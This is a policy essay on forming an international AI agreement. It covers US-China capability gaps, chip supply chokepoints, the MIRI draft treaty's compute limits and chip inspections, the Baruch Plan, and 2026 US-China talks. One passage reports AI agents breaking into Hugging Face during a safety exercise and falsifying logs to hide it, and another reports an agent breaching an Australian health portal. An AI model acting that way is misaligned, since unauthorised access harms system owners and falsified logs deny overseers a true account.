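How close these companies are depends on the test. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested the model on hacking tasks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment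 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat the best earlier open-weight model and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. A founding group that judged capability by public benchmarks might have counted Moonshot as a full equal too early, at least for cyber risk.

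Europe has no developer in this class. Its best-known company is Mistral AI in Paris, which Epoch describes as having relatively little compute compared with OpenAI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent owns the computers and could move the work. If European states belong in a founding group, they would have to qualify for some other reason, such as the size of their market or the chipmaking machines built in the Netherlands.

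### States that control something builders need

Some states can't build a frontier model but could slow down those that can. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the chip components that can run short, including the logic die, which does the calculating, the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data, and the packaging that joins the parts. A few companies in a few places make most of these components, or the machines and materials used to make them.

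| State | What it supplies | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of almost every leading AI chip | TSMC |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers, and machines that coat and inspect wafers | Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu, JSR and others |

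None of the four trains frontier models, so a group that only wanted to exchange warnings could do without them. But it would take several of them to deny chips to would-be builders, most obviously through export controls.

These positions are eroding, though slowly. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* notes that TSMC began production in the United States in 2025. China is trying to replace all four suppliers at once. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1 per cent in 2028. It projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold over those two years as Chinese manufacturers learn to make more. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory will grow, because Huawei is still limited to an older generation of manufacturing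 processes.

The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure, since a hundredfold increase from anything near 4 per cent would take Huawei well past Nvidia's present output. The article's other calculation is more useful for choosing members. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. A US export decision could therefore change which states can build advanced systems sooner than growth in Chinese chip production could.

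Cutting off supplies also takes time to work, because the chips already delivered keep running. But new computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a developer that stopped buying would soon have a small fraction of its rivals' capacity.

### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

A newcomer with enough chips still has to know how to use them, and some of that knowledge is tacit, learned only by practice. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for their 1995 article on such knowledge, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

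Designers of nuclear weapons used computer programs to predict how a weapon would explode, but the programs simplified the physics. The designers had to judge which simplifications were acceptable for a given design, and new designers took years to acquire that judgement by working beside older ones and seeing their predictions succeed or fail in tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing and design stopped for long enough, and the last experienced designers retired, the world would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. A later generation would have to redevelop the skill even if it still had the documents.

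The history of the atomic bomb's spread suggests that designing one is not mainly a matter of information. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. After that test, the Soviet Union knew a bomb was possible and had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it needed four years. Britain, which had sent physicists to Los Alamos, took from January 1947 to October 1952. If information were the main requirement, both should have taken less time than the United States.

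Another explanation is that both countries had fewer resources than the United States and had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years however good the designers are. An American experiment also suggests that know-how may not have been the main obstacle. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and by 1967 they had a design that experts thought credible, though they never had to build it. So the nuclear record doesn't clearly show how much of the delay came from know-how and how much from materials. The same difficulty comes up with AI, where know-how and chips both matter.

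### How well AI know-how keeps

Know-how spreads from AI companies more easily than it did from weapons laboratories. Researchers change employers, sometimes for rivals, and many methods appear in published papers. A trained model is also a file, so someone who copies its weights can use it without the skill needed to make it, whereas someone who copies a bomb design still has to build the bomb. Having the copy does not give a state the ability to build the next model, however, so it may have an advanced system long before it can make one.

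A rival that can't copy a model can also imitate it through distillation, which means collecting the stronger model's answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch's Anson Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold.

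Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model, and one with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 per cent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model scored 49.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5. A company can also keep its best model from the public so that rivals cannot distil it.

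Several breakthroughs have spread fast. Ho cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek had a capable open version four months later (*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*). Once rivals know that something can be done, they know where to put their effort, which may explain some of this speed.

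Others have spread slowly. The same analysis found that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Meta, which had plenty of money and chips, finally did it. DeepSeek's next-generation model came late because the company tried to train it on Huawei chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so engineers must learn by trial and error what Nvidia's users can look up or ask a colleague.

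A comparison of two American firms gives some idea of how much skill matters. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI, now SpaceXAI, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, released a month later. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general capability with less than a seventh of the compute. The difference in scores is small enough to be chance, but the extra compute clearly did not give xAI a lead.

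Failed attempts are probably underrepresented in this evidence, since companies announce the models that work and rarely publish the training runs they abandon. Even so, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they could copy what American developers had learned. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to delay a well-equipped follower by months, perhaps a year. It probably keeps chip factories hard to copy for much longer, and a follower without chips gains little from hiring someone who knows how to run a hundred thousand of them.

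### How far behind the followers are

The best-documented measure of the delay compares open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. For each day of that period, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their test was lenient, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

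Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's figure to seven or eight months. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

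In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models released in February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has few exercises of that length. It also says its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

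By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the lag grew again after July. Epoch's general index shows the lag growing slightly, from three months between 2023 and late 2025 to four in 2026, while AISI's tests show it shrinking. These figures don't justify forecasting that the lag will soon disappear or soon grow to years. They are also only a rough measure of China's lag behind the United States, although most of the leading open models are Chinese.

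scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, makes a distinction that matters here. All these studies look backward and ask how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. A treaty designer needs the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if both keep moving at the same pace as before.

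### The arithmetic of spread

Falling costs give an estimate of how long an actor with a smaller budget will take to match today's frontier. Suppose that reaching the frontier costs C today and that the cost of that same capability falls by a factor f every year, as methods improve and chips get cheaper. After t years it costs C/fᵗ. An actor with 1/R of today's frontier budget can afford it when fᵗ = R, so t = ln R / ln f.

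If the frontier budget is $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's compute bill for 2026, an actor with R = 100 has $500 million, which dozens of governments and many companies could raise. The table gives the waiting time in years for illustrative values of f.

| Share of today's frontier budget | f = 1.5 | f = 3 | f = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| One hundredth | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
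| One thousandth | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Researchers disagree about f. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That makes f about 2.8 before counting cheaper chips, and their range of 5 to 14 months gives 1.8 to 5.3. Hans Gundlach and colleagues disputed what that average means in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Over the same eleven years, they could trace less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5 a year, to innovations that help at small scale. They attributed most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, an actor with a small budget benefits from progress much less than the leaders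 do, and the first column of the table may describe its prospects better than the second.

Actual followers have caught up faster than any column in the table predicts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. At f = 6, the formula predicts a delay of 16 months. Matching the observed delay would require an f of about 170, which is more than anyone attributes to better methods and cheaper chips alone. Distillation and tuning to public benchmarks probably each explain part of the difference, and the compute estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong. The formula fits an actor that has to build a system on its own, but it overestimates the delay for one that can learn from a stronger model's answers.

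A follower that reaches today's frontier can still be far behind the leader, which will have advanced in the meantime. Suppose f is 3 and the leader's budget grows 2.5-fold a year, about the rate at which sales of AI compute have grown since 2024. A follower that starts at a hundredth of the leader's budget and never increases it matches today's frontier after 4.2 years. By then the leader can afford over 4,000 times as much effective compute as it can today. If the follower's budget also grows 2.5-fold a year, the wait falls to 2.3 years, but the follower stays 2.3 years behind as long as both budgets keep growing at that rate, and it can catch up only if its budget grows faster than the leader's.

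Which gap matters depends on the danger. If a system becomes dangerous at a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in common software, every actor that reaches that level adds to the risk, however far ahead the leaders are. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. In such a case, the leaders' better models help defenders, and AISI regards the followers' lag as time for defenders to prepare. If the danger instead comes from the most advanced system, because it escapes control or gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a follower two years behind adds little risk until the leaders stop. A cap on training would stop the leaders, and followers could then catch up.

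### How long a membership list would stay accurate

A list of the states that can train frontier models would include the United States, and China if the designers accept a lag of several months, and would probably stay accurate for two or three years. Ho thinks the gap between the two is unlikely to narrow much in that time, and no third country has the compute to join them soon. He is less sure about the longer run, and two developments could upset the forecast sooner. A low-cost breakthrough would let other states reach the frontier, while AI systems that speed up AI research might put the leaders too far ahead for China to catch up. A list of firms would need revising at least once a year.

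A list of everyone able to build a system as capable as today's best would go out of date sooner. Well-funded followers could join it within a year, and actors with a hundredth of the frontier budget could join in roughly three to four years if f is between 3 and 6. The designers of a cap would have to work from this list once the cap had stopped the leaders. A five-year cap would therefore have to include states that are far from the frontier when it begins, or keep them from getting the chips.

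No membership list could cover everyone able to use an advanced system. If developers keep releasing open weights, nearly everyone will be able to use each advance about four to seven months later. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer caught up with the frontier within a year. An agreement aimed at misuse would have to take effect before the weights are public, so it would need the participation of the handful of companies able to publish them, most of which are now in China.

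## Starting with the United States and China

The United States and China are the only countries at or near the frontier of AI, so a group of two would include every frontier country. About 82 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in one of the two, and their companies make nearly all the leading models. Negotiation is also simpler between two governments, which have one bargain to strike, than among five, which would form ten pairs.

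Starting with these two would also address the rivalry that makes each hurry. In the weeks before he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Donald Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, to preserve the country's lead over China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. An agreement among American allies would leave that reason for haste in place, but one that also limited China would weaken it, provided each side could tell whether the other was complying.

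In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is close to the 2.1 years it would take a developer with a tenth of today's frontier budget to afford today's frontier training, if costs fall threefold a year. Adding China would therefore make the pause about four times as long, but still short.

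### What two founders can't settle between them

The same estimate shows the main weakness of starting with only two states. If the least careful builder determines the outcome for everyone, two careful builders can only postpone the problem, and a third could use the pause to catch up.

The pair doesn't control the chip supply either. The United States has a lot of influence over the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, but would need their help to keep chips from a third builder.

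The two governments also want different things from a deal because the United States is ahead. A cap would require the United States to give up its lead and China to promise to stay behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that any talks on cooperation are complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the American broadcaster VOA reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, suggested that the talks depend on the lead that China is trying to close. He said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

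In the same interview, Bessent said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Other states would have no say in rules made that way, whether the United States wrote them alone or with China.

### A draft treaty with two founders

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft is the most detailed public proposal for an agreement founded by the United States and China. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. ASI is more capable than HLMI, but the draft is intended to halt progress earlier, before AI systems can automate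 AI research.

An Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would adopt the budget, set policy and appoint the head of a technical body that ran inspections and adjusted the limits. The council could initiate decisions only by consensus, but any one member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states could join the agreement, and the founders could later add some of them to the council or invite them to its debates.

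The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

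The technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that it judged safe.

These limits are low. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training GPT-5 took 66 times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will let a run of 10²⁴ operations produce a more capable model than it does now.

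A low limit greatly increases the number of actors that the agreement has to restrain. Under the draft's optimistic assumptions about chip performance, 10²⁴ operations take about 280,000 hours on one H100 chip. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that would cost around $560,000, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. Two countries may be able to stop training at today's frontier for a couple of years, but they can't enforce a limit this low without controlling chips almost everywhere.

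The draft therefore regulates chips as well as training. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Members would update their registers every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips and let inspectors watch any chips being destroyed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

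Most of those factories are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so Taiwan could hardly join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear control. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The precedent is useful, though Taiwan has far more to lose from limits on chips than it had from limits on its nuclear industry.

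Members would normally refuse to sell states outside the agreement AI chips or the machines that make them. Only members could own or run large clusters. If an outsider started trying to build ASI anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project in other ways. The commentary on the draft compares the danger of an outsider's ASI to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange and says members must treat it accordingly. A state that declined to join would therefore lose access to the technology and might still face enforcement.

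A third state that joined would not gain much control. A French or Indian laboratory would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector for a medium-sized training run, while each founder would need only the other's approval. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power lies and that an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. They expect nearly all states to join once the two founders have.

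### Checking a rival's chips

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. How much hidden chips matter depends on how quickly they could do something dangerous. According to the draft's commentary, 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters and to a training run of the size Epoch estimates for GPT-5. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each cluster would be to find.

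| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to a GPT-5-sized run | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 132 years | Not required |
| 100 | 117 days | 21 years | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 2.1 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 77 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 8 days | Easy |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could break the limit within two weeks, and its rival might never find out. But with those chips it would need more than two years to repeat a training run that OpenAI completed in 2025. To finish within a few months, it would need around 10,000 chips in one place, and such a site draws enough power for intelligence agencies to notice. The gap between the legal limit and today's frontier gives inspectors a margin for error.

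Progress in training methods would shrink the margin, which is why the draft also bans research that advances AI towards ASI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, after three years 1,000 chips could match GPT-5 in about 29 days. If the compute that small projects need falls only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests, the same chips would take 229 days. So the value of the research ban depends partly on how fast training methods have improved in the past, which researchers still dispute.

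It would also be the hardest part to check, because a new training method can exist only in one person's notes. Few people have the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and the draft relies on governments interviewing and watching them. It also provides for whistleblowers. These measures might work in the United States, where researchers often talk to journalists and change employers. It is harder to see why an American president would trust interviews with researchers employed by the Chinese military, or why Xi would trust the American equivalent.

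Even counting the chips that exist now would be difficult. Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China has too wide a range for American analysts to use it to tell whether a Chinese register was complete. If China honestly declared 99 per cent of about 2 million chips, 20,000 would still be missing. Those could complete a GPT-5-sized training run in 39 days if they were in a single data centre, but they would be nearly useless for it if they were scattered among hundreds of offices. The United States has about seven times as many chips, so China would have the same worry on a larger scale.

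Inspectors also have to know how declared chips are being used. At first they would need continuous physical access, which could expose trade and military secrets. Eventually, a mechanism built into the chips could report their use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that designers would need two to five years to make such a mechanism strong enough to resist a competent government, though weaker versions might be ready within months.

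Inspection would give little protection if one side left the agreement. A government that expelled the inspectors from one site with 100,000 H100s could finish a GPT-5-sized run in about eight days. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues, who acknowledge the problem, chose to keep the chips at a few known sites that other members could disable. The agreement therefore depends on each founder believing that the other would attack or sabotage its data centres if it cheated.

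### What the draft's authors concede, and their answers to objections

Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to halt development. Because the political will is missing, they propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. They admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of secrets, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They describe their numerical limits as guesses and say that a new approach to AI that needed fewer chips could defeat the scheme.

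Scher and colleagues argue that a shorter pause may not be enough because nobody knows how long it will take to make ASI safe. They say governments should prepare for a halt lasting decades, which they can always end earlier. Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do the safety research, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems good enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Both answers depend on their view that the danger is extreme. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the agreement, but a government that put the chance at one in ten thousand would consider the same measures far out of proportion to the risk.

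Their reply to the worry about authoritarianism is less convincing. Tracking chips and researchers would give governments new powers of surveillance. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. But they also argue that nobody is on course to build an obedient one, so they are weighing a likely harm of the agreement against an outcome they consider improbable.

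Another difficulty is the lack of a clear arms control precedent for a cap of this kind between major powers, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The MIRI draft cites many precedents for its separate parts, such as the ship limits of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the on-site inspections under the 1991 START treaty on nuclear missiles. Scher and colleagues say these precedents show that the measures are feasible, but not that they would work here. None of the precedents stopped a technology before anyone had it. The closest attempt between two rivals came in 1946, when only one of them had the bomb.

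### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission whose twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. American officials had already begun work on a proposal. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the State Department published that March, argued that inspection alone would fail because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. It recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a national government would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose.

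Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the American plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. It kept the international authority and added punishment for violators. The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only after the control system was working. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

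Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect. They would discuss control separately, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Both positions made sense for the side that held them. Under the American sequence, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet territory and uranium while the United States still had the only bombs, and Moscow would have had to trust the Americans to give them up at the end. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own. The Soviet Union was already trying to, under an urgent programme that Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

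The dispute over the veto was about the same fear. American allies had a majority in the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union expected to lose any vote on whether it had cheated. Some of the Americans who had drafted the original report thought Baruch's demand was unnecessary, because if a great power seized the authority's plants, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule was.

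The commission approved the substance of Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote achieved nothing. Talks continued until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the plan. Stalin wanted his own bomb and might have refused any inspection that would have stopped him from building one. Some also doubt that the American offer was sincere, since the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July while the commission was meeting. The episode can't show that a fairer sequence would have failed, because neither side offered one.

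Some of the conditions are better for AI. China trails by months and already has capable models, so it would not be giving up a technology that only its rival had. Both founders would declare their chips within the same 120 days. But a dispute like the one in 1946 could easily arise. The MIRI draft lets owners keep using models they trained before it took effect, so American companies would keep the best models while Chinese companies could not legally train anything to match them. China might demand that the United States shut those models down first, and the United States would want to see China's chips before doing so.

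The MIRI draft lets each founder keep a veto, as Gromyko wanted. This makes it easier for a great power to join but harder to punish one. The council approves surprise inspections of suspected sites and needs consensus for its proactive decisions, so on that wording either founder could block an inspection of its own data centres. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, and the draft obliges members to tolerate such independent checking. The agreement would therefore depend on what each founder could find out and do by itself.

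### What the two governments have agreed

The real talks are far more modest. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, a White House fact sheet said that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not mean that the talks are limited to the ASI of the MIRI draft. The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. The governments also agreed to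 speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The Chinese account matches the American one on the main points. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue, the November round and the incident channel. The two sides differed over the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term super intelligence, while the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording. They also described the purpose differently. In the Chinese record of the meeting, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (quoted in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*). Preventing misuse is a bigger task than exchanging views and warnings.

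Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Publicly, however, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, and said in Washington that AI must always stay under human control. But China gives up little by calling for shared rules while the United States refuses them, so these speeches don't show whether Xi would accept a limit on Chinese developers. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that both leaders have resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow down.

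In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), and he warned against illusions about how far their interests coincide.

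Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting at a time of new American restrictions on AI chips. At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. Xi asked that the two countries coordinate against security risks. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Trump had also called for cooperation, but the ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

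A day later, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached a more definite agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower version would allow a drone to choose small targets by itself. Either version would go further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither includes a way to check compliance. A military could change its software to add or remove the step where an officer approves an attack, and an officer with two seconds to approve a machine's choice would count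 as involved without having time to assess it.

When Bessent spoke, Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The remaining business for that meeting was mainly trade. They still had to complete a set of tariff cuts and decide what to do about their tariff truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

### Which purposes the arrangement can serve

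A system for warning of AI incidents needs only two members, and it is the only kind of AI arrangement the United States and China have agreed to build. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, also said that most governments have no AI department for a foreign official to call.

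Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Two incidents in 2026 show what that would cover. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. That incident would count because the target was American. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but the channel would not have to cover that incident because the portal was Australian. Even if the two founding members only exchange warnings, they leave out countries that their AI systems can harm.

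The exchange of testing practices could develop into shared standards, but at present neither government has to adopt what the other recommends. The exchange might still help, because if Chinese and American testers learn to recognise the same dangerous abilities, their governments will at least be discussing the same thing when one sends a warning. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this kind of conversation about risk the realistic short-term goal.

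The United States and China are not discussing a cap on training. Trump has rejected outside limits, and nothing the two governments have announced restricts what either may build, so the MIRI draft's thresholds, chip registers and inspectors have no counterpart in the talks. Joint development is even further off. Greer called advanced American chips "crown jewels" and said they were not part of the September negotiations. November's export restrictions are meant to keep China from renting chips abroad that it is not allowed to buy.

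The talks could conceivably become the first stage of something stricter, since Scher and colleagues also begin with transparency and confidence-building. McGuire doubts this will happen soon. He said September's limited results may already be close to the most the present relationship can support.

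## Starting with allies, or without the United States

If the United States and China won't go beyond exchanging warnings, rules for advanced AI could begin with a group that leaves out one or both of them. The United States and its allies could agree on stricter rules and bring China in later, or a coalition of smaller economies could act without either power. Governments have already formed several similar, loose AI groups, which provide some evidence of how much each kind can do.

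### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) explores four institutions that could reinforce one another. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. A company planning a run above a threshold (he uses 10²⁶ operations) would have to notify its government, protect the model from theft and share its safety tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonise the national rules and monitor whether states applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large numbers of the newest AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together.

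Belfield's threshold is a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, and crossing it would bring scrutiny instead of a ban, so the rules would affect only a few companies. The chip agreement would also need only five founders: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A chip register could begin with reports from six companies.

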